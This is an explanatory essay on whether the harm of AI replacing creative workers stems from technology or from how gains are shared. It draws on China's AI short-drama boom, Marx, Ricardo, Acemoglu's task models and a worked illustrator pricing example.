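# Automation of creative work as a distributional problem, and the policy options for displaced workers

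## What the claim says, and how creative workers earn a living

The automation of creative work is the use of machines for tasks that illustrators, writers, musicians, designers, actors and film crews do for pay. Since the early 2020s it has mostly meant generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. Many people who made a living from such work have lost some or all of it, and people disagree about what causes the harm. Some blame the machines themselves and may want to keep them out of some kinds of work altogether. Others blame the way societies share income, ownership and free time, and think the same machines would do little damage, perhaps even some good, under different arrangements. They look to taxes, cash payments, licence fees or shared ownership as remedies.

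One of the fastest changes has come in China's short dramas, serials made for phone screens with very short episodes. Oksana, a 26-year-old actress, had back-to-back bookings on them until a few months ago. That work has all but disappeared because many of the companies that used to hire her now generate their dramas with AI instead of filming them, according to *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026). Another actor, Liu Yuzhan, spent several months at home without work and now drives deliveries. Producers released around 550,000 short dramas in the first ten months of 2026, 17 times the total for all of 2025, and made more than 94% of them with AI, according to *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. The better AI dramas cost about a tenth as much as live-action ones. By July, pay had fallen by over 50% for leading actors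 and by more than 80% on average for mid-tier actors, according to figures from the state broadcaster CCTV cited in Chen's *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters* (2026).

The fall in pay is better evidence of what actors have lost than the large AI share of new titles. The total of 550,000 titles is 17 times last year's, which implies roughly 32,000 titles in 2025, and the 6% made without AI come to 33,000. So if the regulator counted the same way in both years, the number of titles made without AI may hardly have fallen. Perhaps the remaining shoots are smaller and hire fewer people. Chen blames shrinking investment as well as AI.

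Oksana also watches the AI dramas. She calls herself obsessed with them and falls asleep to the sound at night. She has more to watch than she could ever finish, at little or no cost, but she has lost most of her living as an actress. The view that the problem lies in how the gains from automation are shared starts from the fact that she has both gained and lost.

### Three versions of one claim

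Displacement here means the loss of paid work because a machine now does the task. It can be partial. If an illustrator's commissions fall from ten a month to six because AI tools do the other four, the illustrator has lost those four to displacement. The distributional claim is that displacement harms people because of how gains, ownership and security are shared, not because of the technology. People who hold this view can mean quite different things by it.

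Some people who call the automation of creative work a distributional problem mean that the gains exceed the losses, so the winners could pay the losers in full and still come out ahead. This is the compensation version of the claim.

Some people who make this claim mean that the problem is who owns the machines. If workers or the public owned them, they argue, the income that now goes to a few companies would reach the people whose work the machines took over.

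Some mean that less paid work is good as long as people's income is secure. In this free-time version, losing a job hurts mainly because most people live on their wages. These ideas go back in part to Karl Marx and Oscar Wilde.

Some versions of the claim can be true while others are false. The compensation version could be true even if nobody is compensated, since it is only about what the winners could afford to pay. A society could also spread ownership widely and still have many people who are miserable without their work, which would count against the free-time version and leave the ownership version partly right.

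Compensation, in the strict sense, is a transfer large enough to leave those who lose from a change no worse off. Suppose a magazine pays an illustrator $500 for a picture, then switches to an AI tool that does the job for $20. The magazine is $480 better off. If the illustrator can fill the time with other work worth $200 to her, she is $300 worse off, and the magazine could give her $300 and keep $180. If she finds no other use for the time, she is $500 worse off, and the magazine's saving does not cover her loss. The total gains then exceed her loss only if we also count the AI company's profit on the $20 and the benefit to people who would never have paid $500 for a picture but are glad to have one at $20. Whether the winners could fully compensate the losers therefore depends heavily on new buyers and on what else the displaced person can do.

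Transition support, by contrast, is meant to help displaced workers move to other paid work. It includes measures such as unemployment benefits, retraining, and wage insurance, which covers part of the gap when someone takes a lower-paid job. A worker can find a new job and still earn much less. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics report *Worker Displacement* (2026) covers 3.3 million people who, between 2023 and 2025, lost jobs they had held for at least three years, for various reasons. By January 2026, about 66% of them had work again. But among those who had lost a full-time job and found another, only about 49% earned as much as before or more, down from about 62% two years earlier. A programme that counts a new job as a success would therefore count many people who now earn less.

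### Salaries, commissions, royalties and residuals

Creative workers earn money in several ways, and generative AI reaches each of them differently.

A salary is the simplest way for creative workers to earn a living. Game studios, advertising agencies, newspapers and broadcasters keep designers, writers and editors on staff. An employer that replaces them has to dismiss them, which in many countries entitles them to notice, severance pay or unemployment benefits.

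A commission is a fee for one piece of work, such as a book cover, a jingle or a set of product drawings. The client and the artist agree on the price beforehand, and the relationship ends when the client pays. Day rates for actors and camera crews work in much the same way. A client who switches to AI can stop ordering work without dismissing anyone, and the artist may never learn why.

A royalty is a payment made each time a work or recording is sold or used. A novelist earns a share of each copy sold, and a songwriter earns a small sum when a station or streaming service plays the song. Publishers often pay authors an advance, a sum up front that the book's royalties must cover before the author receives any more. Royalties on old work continue when new work stops coming in, but for most people they provide only a small income. AI-generated work threatens that income gradually, as listeners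 and readers spend their time on it instead.

Residuals are payments to actors, writers and directors when a film or show is reused, for example when a channel repeats it or a streaming service carries it. In American film and television, unions negotiate them with the studios. Residuals depend on a human cast and crew, so no actor is owed anything for a series with invented faces and synthetic voices, however often people watch it. Chinese rules illustrate this gap. According to Xinhua, producers must get explicit consent before they use a person's face or voice in AI content. That protects Oksana from being copied without her consent, but it gives her no claim on a drama whose lead is entirely AI-generated.

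Most careers mix these. The sociologists Petre and Ticona describe in *The Starving Artist vs. A.I* how the illustrator and concept artist Karla Ortiz supported herself in her early years by colouring comics and making art for video game companies. Those jobs made her a better artist, and she told them she could not have lived as an artist without the work.

### Why so many work outside employment protection

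The European Union had almost 1.79 million artists and writers in 2024, and about 45% of them were self-employed, compared with 13.6% of all workers, according to *Resilient by Training, Tired by Flexibility*, an article on Creatives Unite, a platform for Europe's cultural sector. Among all cultural workers, the share is 31.7%, according to Statistics Poland's *Cultural employment in the area of culture in the European Union* (2025). About 68% of artists have more than one job, according to *New free report sheds light on the status of artists*, a summary from the European Audiovisual Observatory. That figure probably does not apply to the whole cultural sector, since Creatives Unite found that having a single job is only slightly less common in cultural work than elsewhere.

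Permanent posts are scarce partly because much creative work comes in short projects. A film needs a large crew for only a few months. A publisher hires an illustrator for one cover and wants a different look for the next book. More people also want to write, paint, act and play music than there are paying jobs, so clients have little need to offer anyone a permanent post. Petre and Ticona stress that this imbalance is far older than AI. The surplus of workers also favours people with connections and enough family money to get through an unpaid internship.

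Creative workers who are independent contractors may have less protection than employees when they lose work. Rules differ from country to country, but Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that many independent contractors in the United States cannot claim unemployment benefits. The usual transition support is designed for people who had an employer and a date on which the job ended.

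The other is measurement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only wage and salary workers as displaced, and excludes all self-employed people. Its interviewers ask every adult about lost work, and one possible answer is that the person's own business failed. The bureau leaves people who give that answer out of the count. A freelance illustrator whose clients have all switched to AI would most likely be among them. American displacement statistics could therefore stay flat while freelance illustration collapsed, and anyone who relies on them will underestimate the damage in the trades where self-employment is most common.

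### Who can gain, and who can lose

Buyers gain most visibly. At least 600 million people in China watch AI short dramas, and the episodes are usually free until a cliffhanger, after which viewers pay to see the rest. But Oksana herself finds that AI dramas get tiresome in the long run, and in November the Chinese regulator began a two-month campaign against shoddy and formulaic ones.

Employers gain too, at least at first. Advertisers in China have begun to use AI actors as a cheaper and more controllable alternative to human ones, according to China Daily's *Job concerns rise as AI-generated actors take roles* (2026). But competition can erase the savings. When every studio can make a drama at a tenth of the old cost, thousands of similar dramas compete for the same viewers. The analytics firm DataEye, cited by Xinhua, estimates that a drama needs about 50 million views to break even, and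 only 1.3% of AI short dramas reach that number.

So the companies that sell the tools and run the platforms seem better placed to make money than the makers as a group. Kling, the video generator of the Chinese firm Kuaishou, took in more than 650 million yuan (nearly 100 million dollars) in the first quarter of 2026. Kuaishou and ByteDance each own both a generator and a platform on which people watch the results, so they can earn from a drama even when its maker loses money. This fits the ownership version of the claim quite well, though revenue is not profit and these models are expensive to run.

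Some creators gain a great deal from AI. A six-person team that includes a former ride-hailing driver and a former delivery worker made *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, which has passed 4 billion views. Its lead planner, who is 54, only began teaching himself AI video in March. Three people born after 2000 made the hit thriller *The Inverse Zone*. One of them told Li and Li (2026), in *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China’s screen industry*, that live-action filming had been far too expensive for a group their size. *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (Sixth Tone, 2026) describes former animators and cinematographers who have found work building the AI systems. Meanwhile, an actor became a delivery driver. Total views and revenue would show progress, but not that the gains and losses fell on different people.

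The losers include incumbents, the people already in an occupation when machines take over its tasks, and later cohorts, the younger people who would have entered it afterwards. Almost half of British illustrators have lost work to generative AI, according to a count by their association reported in Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026). Petre and Ticona worry most about the later cohorts, because the routine jobs that AI replaces soonest are the ones beginners learn on. Later cohorts are also hard to compensate, since nobody can list the people who would have become illustrators.

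Other creative workers lose because someone copies their work. Matty Burnham, a British watercolour artist, found that an account impersonating him had made AI versions of his paintings and was selling them through fake profiles, according to CNN's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026). He would have a complaint even if AI had not reduced any other painter's income. A board member of the Society of Illustrators, quoted in the same article, wants consent for artists as well as fair payment. Paying artists later does not obtain their consent.

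### What would count as evidence

Defenders of the distributional claim can respond to any harm by saying that the gains were not shared generously enough. The claim is testable only if they say beforehand how much sharing they would accept as enough.

A fall in creative jobs is not evidence for one side over the other, because people who blame the machines and people who blame how the gains are shared both expect it.

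The strongest evidence would come from comparing two groups of workers displaced by similar machines, one with a generous settlement or a secure income and one with neither. If the first group did about as well as comparable people who kept their work, and the second did badly for years, then how the gains were shared explains most of the harm. If both groups did equally badly, it explains little. Such clean comparisons are rare, because workers who win good settlements also tend to have strong unions, scarce skills or a growing economy around them.

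Estimates that the gains exceed the losses would also support the compensation version. Evidence that the gains are small, or go mostly to companies and consumers that governments cannot tax to fund compensation, would weaken it. The ownership version predicts less harm where workers or the public own the machines, so a publicly owned firm that treated its displaced workers no better than a private one would count against it. The free-time version can be tested on people who have a secure income and no job, and it is supported if they are healthy, busy and reasonably content. If people whose income is fully replaced are still worse off years later, in health, standing or their sense of being useful, that would count against it, because they lost something the money did not replace.

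Personal accounts also offer some evidence. Luo Xinyuan, a 21-year-old who used to act in short dramas, now plays a martial-arts heroine at a theme park, nearly 13 hours a day in the high season. She told Chen that she always worried about the next job while she was filming, and that she feels more stable now. The distributional claim would predict this, since it treats insecurity as a large part of the harm. But Luo is one person, quoted in a state-run newspaper's cheerful story about tourism, and she had moved to another acting job. We can't infer from her case how Liu feels about deliveries.

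Evidence that a policy failed is the hardest to interpret. If retraining doesn't help displaced workers, the distributional claim may still be true, because retraining may just be a poor way to share the gains from automation. But if cash, retraining, licence fees and shared ownership all failed wherever governments tried them properly, it would hardly matter that a better distribution was possible in theory.

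## Arguments from principle: is lost creative work only lost income?

In the seventeenth century, weavers in Leyden rioted against the ribbon loom, which let an untrained boy do the work by moving a rod, and the town council prohibited it. In Hamburg, the senate ordered the loom burned in public. Marx recounts both events in *Capital Volume One* (1867) before discussing the Luddites, the English workers who smashed factory machinery in the early 1800s. He concludes that workers needed time and experience to learn to "distinguish between machinery and its employment by capital", and the distributional claim descends from that distinction.

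Marx reasons that machines make goods cheaper and more plentiful, so a society has at least as much as before with which to feed the people it has thrown out of work. If those people starve, something other than the machine must explain it, and Marx holds that somebody has to answer for the harm. He complains that economists of his day also considered machinery as such blameless, but took this to mean that the suffering hardly existed. He mocks them by having Bill Sykes, the robber from Dickens's *Oliver Twist*, tell a jury that the knife cut the traveller's throat and ask whether they want to abolish knives and return to barbarism.

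Oscar Wilde starts instead from the belief that most work is not worth doing. In *The Soul of Man*, Wilde (1900) imagines a man who owns a machine that does the work of five hundred. The five hundred go hungry while the owner takes far more than he needs. Wilde blames "our property system and our system of competition", and thinks everyone would benefit if everyone owned the machine. Machines could then mine the coal and clean the streets while people enjoyed their leisure or made beautiful things. He does not consider a machine that could also make the beautiful things.

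When asked about technological unemployment in a 2015 online question session, the physicist Stephen Hawking said that if machines produce everything we need, the outcome will depend on distribution (Tegmark, 2015, *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*). Everyone could live in luxurious leisure, or most people could end up miserably poor if the machines' owners successfully lobbied against redistribution. He thought the trend so far was towards poverty. Keynes and later post-work writers also imagined a life with little paid work, but Hawking's answer covered only how wealth would be shared, not how people would spend their time.

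In a 2021 podcast interview, which the blog post *Ted Chiang* quotes at length, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang said that most fears of AI are best understood as fears of capitalism. He thought people would fear new technology much less if the whole world ran like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. Not every technology would become benign, he added, but people could weigh a technology's merits without worrying so much about what corporations would do with it.

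Two essays apply the claim directly to artists. In *AI is not the real enemy of artists*, written for Australia's Ethics Centre, Dean (2023) separates amateurs, who make art for love, from professionals, who work to a client's brief, and from the few "purists" who can live on the art they want to make. AI mainly threatens the professionals, and Dean thinks the market had already alienated them from their work. He would spend the wealth from AI on a basic income, public funding or a shorter working week, so that artists would no longer have to sell their work. Clarissou (2023) is more critical of artists in *Artisanal Intelligence*, a Marxist essay republished on Red Sails, and sees freelancers as artisans who want an exemption from what industry has already done to everyone else. Clarissou would have them join unions and fight for collective ownership instead of stronger copyright.

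### The argument in four premises

These writers disagree about a good deal, but most of what they say fits one argument:

1. Generative AI lets a society have at least as many pictures, songs, films and texts as before, and equally good ones, with less labour.
2. What people lose when it displaces them is income, and the security and free time that income buys.
3. Rules about ownership and sharing decide who has income and security, and a society can change those rules while keeping the machines.
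4. If changing the rules would remove a harm while the machines stayed, then the rules cause the harm and the machines do not.

Therefore, the harm of displacement comes from the rules and not from the technology.

The economists whom Marx mocks reject premise 3, because they cannot imagine anyone but capitalists employing machinery. Hawking accepts that a society could share the wealth but worries that the owners would prevent it. His worry affects what artists should do now. Walter, in *The problem is not AI*, tells creative workers that they will never succeed in smashing the machines and must put all their effort into changing society. He offers no reason to think that changing society is easier than restricting one tool, so an illustrator with rent due next month might sensibly try to restrict the tool.

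Premise 4 may be the weakest. An illustrator loses her income because AI exists and because she lives by selling pictures. Removing either cause would prevent the harm, so if that is enough to blame the rules, it is enough to blame the machine too. To blame only the rules, we need a further reason to keep the machine, and the natural one is that it does a lot of good. The critic McAvan (2023), in *Make it new?*, denies that it does. She would ban content generators in Australia outright, or at the very least nationalise them. Proposing both a ban on the machine and a change in its ownership is consistent, since a harm with two causes can have two remedies. Some economists add that a society can also influence which machines companies build.

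### Rushkoff's objection

In *Artificial Creativity*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff (2024) accepts the whole argument as applied to cab drivers. He says that replacing most of them would be no crime as long as they still got to live and enjoy the results, because they drive for the money and would rather be playing softball or making music. But he says the creative industries are different, since music is what the drivers would do if they did not have to drive. If he is right, premise 2 is false for creative work, because people who lose it lose something they wanted for its own sake. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises a similar concern, that workers may feel cut off from the activities through which they express who they are.

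The obvious reply is that wanting to make art is different from wanting a job in it. Wilde points out that Byron, Shelley and Browning had private means and never did a day's work for hire. Clarissou points to fan fiction and to mods, which are additions to video games that players make but don't sell. One modder made a rug for the game *Morrowind* from pieces of many AI-generated images. Rushkoff himself grants much of this, since he separates creativity from the creative industries and thinks AI threatens the industries more.

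The reply is a good argument against the idea that art needs a market, but a weaker argument that artists lose nothing when the market disappears. Wilde's poets had publishers and readers as well as money, and no reader could have a machine write a passable poem.

### The illustrator on full pay

Suppose an illustrator loses every commission to AI, and the state pays her what she used to earn, adjusted for inflation, for the rest of her life. If she had lost only income, she would now be better off than before, because she would have the same money and more free time. Some illustrators would probably agree. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites a study in which 99% of the visual artists polled disliked AI and 85% refused to use it, but this hostility doesn't settle whether artists lose more than income, since either lost income or something else could explain it.

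The philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog think that, besides money, work gives people the chance to become really good at something, contribute to other people's lives, do things together and earn respect, according to Justice Everywhere's *On what we should get out of work (other than money!)*.

An illustrator whose lost income is fully replaced can still draw, and she no longer has to draw what clients want. But she loses the problems she would never have set herself and the art director who sent back weak sketches. Classes, shared studios and grants could replace some of that. In other arts, a personal income would not be enough to continue the practice. A cinematographer on full pay cannot shoot a feature film alone, so productions would need public money too.

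An artist who keeps her job may lose more of her creative practice than one who is out of work. If the magazine kept one illustrator, at her old salary, to correct mistakes in AI pictures, she would lose no income but would no longer make the pictures herself. Marx made a similar point about factories, where lighter labour became a kind of torture because the machine "deprives the work of all interest". When Rushkoff tried AI on his graphic novel, he did the grunt work of feeding in characters and histories, while the AI did the fun part, thinking up scenes. Higher pay would not make the illustrator's job interesting, but a say in how the magazine uses AI might. Marx thought factories misused machinery when they made workers into parts of it.

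The loss of being needed is much harder to put right. *Good Work*, a philosophy paper, argues that in most cases people want work, and the self-realisation that comes with it, only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. If that is correct, an illustrator with enough money to draw for herself for the rest of her life would still be missing something. The state could commission pictures from her, but if everyone knows that a machine would do as well, she will know that the commission is a kindness. She might be needed as a teacher or a carer instead, and for many people that would be enough. But her pictures will be needed again only if people come to want pictures made by a person or a rule keeps the machine out, and money cannot guarantee either.

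**Recognition.** Freelancers interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) connected their lost orders with a loss of respect for creative work, which a monthly payment would not restore. According to Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice*, the philosopher Michael Sandel uses "contributive justice" to mean the recognition of what a person contributes, and treats it as a counterpart to distributive justice. On his view, a society could distribute income fairly and still wrong illustrators by failing to recognize their contribution.

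But not every loss of esteem is a wrong. *Dream machine* (2026) argues that moral objections to AI art often mask a defence of professional status and artificial scarcity. That seems unfair to people who have lost their living, but somewhat persuasive in the case of the illustrator on full pay. If people admired her partly because few others could make a picture, others gain when she loses that admiration, and it is not clear that anyone has a duty to restore it. Prizes, credits and public commissions could restore some recognition. Reliable labels would help artists who are falsely accused of using AI.

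Replacing an established illustrator's income does nothing for the 19-year-old who would have started on small commissions. Rushkoff once evaluated ten screenplays a week for a talent agency, and says it taught him more about screenwriting than any course in film school. AI now does that job. He compares such work to a surgeon letting a trainee stitch up the patient because trainees need the practice. Hospitals pay people while they learn, and a government could do the same for apprentice illustrators. But while patients will need the trainee once she is a surgeon, the apprentice may finish with great skill and no clients, and it is hard to say how many people would put in the years.

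The loss of a culture made by people falls on readers and viewers, whatever happens to the illustrator's income. Rushkoff thinks music carries meaning from one person to another, so "someone has to be home". *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (Erickson, 2025) records a related argument from Chiang, who asked an audience to imagine a machine that makes a new, profoundly moving image at every press of a button. He doubts that anyone could react to each one with rapture, as they might to Picasso's *Guernica*, because part of a painting's value lies in knowing how it came about. If he is right, premise 1 is false for some of culture, because the society has more pictures but less of what people valued in them.

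It is uncertain how much of culture this applies to. Oksana, the Chinese actress, falls asleep to AI dramas, and plenty of people never look for the name under a magazine illustration. Rushkoff and McAvan also argue that AI can only average or recombine what already exists. This objection is weaker than Chiang's because it depends on what the models can do in a given year, while his would hold even if the machine's images were measurably indistinguishable from those in a museum. An essay on the site Bot Populi proposes that governments treat art as social infrastructure, a public good and not just an economic sector. Public funding on those terms could keep human-made art available but could not make people prefer it.

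Full pay also leaves aside the complaint that companies trained their models on the illustrator's pictures without asking her.

### Can the claim be false?

Someone who holds the distributional claim could reply that all of these are still failures of social organisation, and that a better society would pay apprentices, label human work, honour illustrators and perhaps require magazines to use them for some covers. But a ban on image generators is also a social arrangement, and it would give illustrators their commissions back. If "social arrangements" includes such a ban, then no harm that a machine could do would count against the claim, because the claim would no longer contradict the view that the machines are to blame.

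Defenders of the distributional claim have to say in advance how much sharing would be enough and which arrangements count. A fair limit, which I think most of them could accept, would include who gets money, who owns the machines, how much free time people have and what public services they receive, but exclude rules that reserve tasks for people. The illustrator on full pay then becomes a real test of the claim. It holds easily for her income, and fairly well for the practice of drawing and the training of beginners. It fails for her being needed as an illustrator, because nothing within those limits can restore that.

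Chiang's version is less open to objection than most, because he said "most" fears and allowed that some technologies would be harmful even in a world like Denmark. He has since given an example in *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (Princeton Center for Digital Humanities, 2025), where he told students to think hard about using generative AI even if its environmental, labour and copyright problems were "magically resolved". He compared having it write their essays to bringing a forklift into the weight room.

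The limit is harder to draw for people who care mainly about ownership. If illustrators owned their magazine, they could vote not to use AI, which would keep the work for them without a law reserving it. Clarissou's unions could seek a similar result by bargaining for clauses on how employers use AI. It seems right to count such a vote in favour of the ownership version, since the owners chose it. But the magazine would still have to compete with rivals that pay $20 a picture, so the vote would protect its illustrators only as long as readers were willing to cover the difference.

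## Economic models: who gains, who loses, and whether losers can be compensated

A magazine that keeps its illustrators has to charge readers more than one that saves money by switching to AI. Economists have argued for two centuries about who gains from the savings that new technology brings. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, first argued that machinery benefited everyone, and later that it could harm workers.

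### Ricardo's reversal

In 1819 Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. By 1821 he had changed his mind, and he said so in a new chapter of the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

Ricardo explains his old view with stockings. Suppose a machine lets the same workers make four times as many, but people want only twice as many. Half the workers lose their jobs, but their employer still has the capital that used to pay them. Because people's appetite for clothes, furniture and ornaments has no obvious limit, he had assumed that this money would go to hiring them to make something else. They would earn the same wages and buy cheaper stockings.

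Ricardo says he was wrong to assume that whenever profits and rents rise, the total output that supports the workers must rise too. He imagines a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays the year's wages. The workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half of them build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 worth of necessities. After taking his usual £2,000, he still owns £20,000. But £14,500 of it is now in buildings, tools and the machine, which leaves only £5,500 for wages, so more than half of the workers lose their jobs. As long as the machine and the remaining workers bring him £2,000 a year, he has no reason to mind that output has halved.

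Ricardo's example is a problem for Marx's argument that a society with machines has at least as much as before to feed the people it throws out of work. In the example, society has half as much, so no change in ownership could feed everyone as well as before until output recovered. Ricardo expected output to recover because cheaper goods would let capitalists save more and hire again.

David Ricardo concluded that workers' fear of machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error", but he still opposed discouraging the use of machines. He thought that inventions usually spread gradually and that a country that held them back would drive its capital abroad, where it would employ none of the country's own workers.

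Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, suspect that events changed Ricardo's mind about machinery. He had rejected a similar argument from the economist John Barton in 1817. Two years later he entered Parliament and joined its committee on poor relief. Hand-loom weavers were protesting at the time, and their real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Their explanation seems plausible, though nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind.

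### Tasks, productivity and wages

In Ricardo's account, workers suffer because so much capital goes into building the machine. Generative AI affects an illustrator more directly, by doing part of her job. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, model this by treating production as a set of tasks, each assigned to either people or machines.

Automation moves some tasks from people to machines, which reduces the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. But automation also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it and have more to spend on other things, and employers need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. This is the productivity effect. In the late eighteenth century it was strong enough that machine-spun yarn created plenty of work for weavers. Technology can also create new tasks that people do better than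 machines, which is called the reinstatement effect. Workers as a group gain or lose depending on how these effects add up.

Workers don't necessarily gain when each of them produces more. Output per worker is average productivity, but an employer deciding whether to hire looks at marginal productivity, which is what one more worker would add. Suppose a studio's AI tool makes every picture the studio can sell, and one artist checks them. Output per artist is very high, but a second artist would add nothing, so the studio has no reason to hire one. Acemoglu and Johnson note that the two kinds of productivity often move together, and in some standard models always do, but nothing in economic theory guarantees it.

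Simple arithmetic gives a sense of how far they can part:

average pay = output per worker × workers' share of output

Automation raises output per worker but lowers workers' share of its value. In American manufacturing, that share fell from 74% to 46% between 1981 and 2016, according to *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026). Average pay could therefore rise only if the value of output per worker grew by more than about 61%.

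New tasks push the share back up. Ethernet, fibre optics and automatic lighting gave electricians work that nobody had done before, and more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. New tasks can restore the income of workers as a group, but the people who lose the old tasks may not get the new ones. Acemoglu and colleagues report that between 1940 and 1980 much of the new work appeared in factories and offices, where automation was also destroying jobs. After 1980 it appeared mostly in professional, technical and managerial occupations, which often require a degree.

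### A thousand illustrations

Suppose clients buy 1,000 illustrations a year at $400 each. Each takes ten hours, and illustrators earn $40 an hour, or $400,000 in all. An AI tool that charges $20 per picture cuts the work to two hours of directing and correcting. Illustrators compete for clients, so the price falls to $100, which just covers two hours' pay and the fee.

What happens to the illustrators' pay depends on how many more pictures clients buy at $100. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If we assume that elasticity is the same at every price, then

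pictures sold = 1,000 × (400 ÷ price)^elasticity

With an elasticity of 1, clients spend the same total as before, so their $400,000 now buys 4,000 pictures. The illustrators get $80 for each, or $320,000, and the tool's maker gets the other $80,000.

The clients' gain is harder to see because it never appears as a payment. Economists call it consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would have paid and the price. Clients save $300 on each of the 1,000 pictures they were already buying, or $300,000 in all. They also buy 3,000 pictures that they would not have bought at $400. Someone who would have paid $150 for one of these gains $50. Under the formula, these smaller gains add up to about $255,000, so the total gain is about $555,000.

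| Elasticity | Pictures sold | Hours of work | Illustrators' pay | Tool fees | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 10,000 | $400,000 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 4,000 | $160,000 | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 8,000 | $320,000 | $80,000 | $555,000 |
| 1.5 | 8,000 | 16,000 | $640,000 | $160,000 | $800,000 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, sales only double, as they did in Ricardo's stocking trade, and illustrators lose 60% of their pay. With an elasticity of 1.5, their pay rises by 60%. They break even at an elasticity of about 1.16. This is above 1 because a fifth of clients' spending now goes to the tool's maker, so total spending has to grow for the illustrators to earn $400,000 again.

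The table keeps the hourly rate at $40, which is realistic only if illustrators with spare hours can leave for other work. If they all stay and undercut one another until they have sold all 10,000 hours, then with an elasticity of 1 the rate falls to $30 and their total pay to $300,000. With an elasticity of 0.5, they couldn't sell all their hours at any rate. Even if they worked for nothing and clients paid only the $20 fee, clients would want fewer than 4,500 pictures, or about 8,900 hours of work.

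The figures for an elasticity of 1.5 may also be too optimistic. The illustrators would need to work 6,000 extra hours, so newcomers would probably take some of the work. If directing an AI tool takes less skill than drawing, many newcomers could enter and the rate would fall. Something like this seems to have happened to American taxi drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the number of drivers rose by around 60% between 2000 and 2018, while drivers' average earnings fell relative to everyone else's, probably because ride-hailing apps removed the need to know the streets.

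Strong demand also helps workers only if people still do some of the work. The surge in Chinese short dramas suggests that lower costs can greatly increase output, though the number of releases doesn't measure sales. But dramas with entirely AI-generated casts provide no hours of work for Oksana, however many are made.

### Whether anyone pays the losers

With an elasticity of 0.5, the illustrators lose $240,000 and the buyers gain $400,000, so the buyers could make up the whole loss and still be $160,000 better off. The compensation version of the distributional claim rests on this test of whether the winners could compensate the losers, which economists call the compensation principle. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed it in 1939. The AI tool passes this test but fails the much stricter Pareto standard, which requires that nobody actually end up worse off, because nothing in the market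 obliges buyers to share their gains with the illustrators.

If the illustrators fill their lost hours with other work at $20 an hour, their loss halves. But the compensation test is harder to pass than the table suggests, because the table assumes a very cheap machine. A machine only slightly cheaper than a person can do great harm for very little benefit. Suppose the tool's maker charged $310 a picture, so that the price fell only from $400 to $390. Clients would still switch. With an elasticity of 1, they would gain about $10,000, while the illustrators would lose about $318,000. If the illustrators found no other work, the clients' gain would cover only a small part of that loss. The maker's profit might cover the rest if it made up most of the $310, but not if the tool cost that much to run.

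Even when the gains are large, they can be hard to collect. With an elasticity of 0.5, the tool's maker takes in only $40,000. A government that took all of it, or illustrators who owned the company outright, could cover at most a sixth of the loss. A charge on each picture would do better but still fall short. At $300, it would return the price to $400 and wipe out the buyers' gain, yet the illustrators would end up with only $380,000. Full compensation would have to come from broader taxes, including taxes on people who never buy an illustration. This weakens the ownership version of the distributional claim wherever competition passes most of the savings on to buyers, since owning the machine then brings in little.

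If one company controlled the tool instead, it could charge up to $320 a picture before clients had any reason to go back to ordinary illustrators. Most of the gain would then go to that company, and a government could tax it. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, expect AI to push markets towards a few dominant firms.

They are fairly optimistic about sharing the gains within one country. Better technology could make everyone better off, although a competitive market may leave some people worse off. They describe the winners' gains as quasi-rents, meaning income that people receive without doing anything extra to earn it. When automation raises the return on capital, for instance, the owners of that capital have usually not contributed to the invention. Governments can therefore tax some of these gains without discouraging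 much useful activity.

But redistribution may cost more than a country can afford, and Korinek and Stiglitz warn that developing countries may have limited scope for it. Borders are a bigger obstacle. Suppose the illustrators live in Manila and their clients live in New York. The buyers' gain is still larger than the illustrators' loss, so the change still passes the compensation test. But the Philippine government can't tax New York magazines on what they save, and the American government has little reason to send money to Manila. No global system exists to make such transfers, and Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that governments would be willing to use one, since they care mainly about their own citizens. They propose international tax rules that would let countries tax more of the digital business done within their borders, and suggest steering innovation towards technologies that create satisfying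 jobs.

### Choosing which machines to build

All of these calculations take an existing machine as given and work out who should pay whom. Acemoglu and colleagues object that companies choose which machines to build, and that this choice is part of the problem. They imagine several AI tools for aircraft mechanics. One guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, making the mechanics' training worthless. Another helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults. Another teaches them to maintain spacecraft, a field with hardly any existing workers to displace. In their view, only technologies that create new tasks, like the last one, are unambiguously good for workers.

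They also explain why the market might lead to bad choices. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, perhaps because a successful product depends on their knowledge. An employer can gain by making these workers replaceable, even if replacing them lowers total output, as long as shareholders get a large enough share of what remains. The $310 tool fits this explanation, since each client saves $10 by switching and ignores what the illustrators lose. Developers build what employers want to buy, and many developers are also pursuing AI that could do most human work. At the paper's launch, Acemoglu said that AI could create many new tasks but "this is not the direction that AI is going", according to The Hamilton Project, which published the paper.

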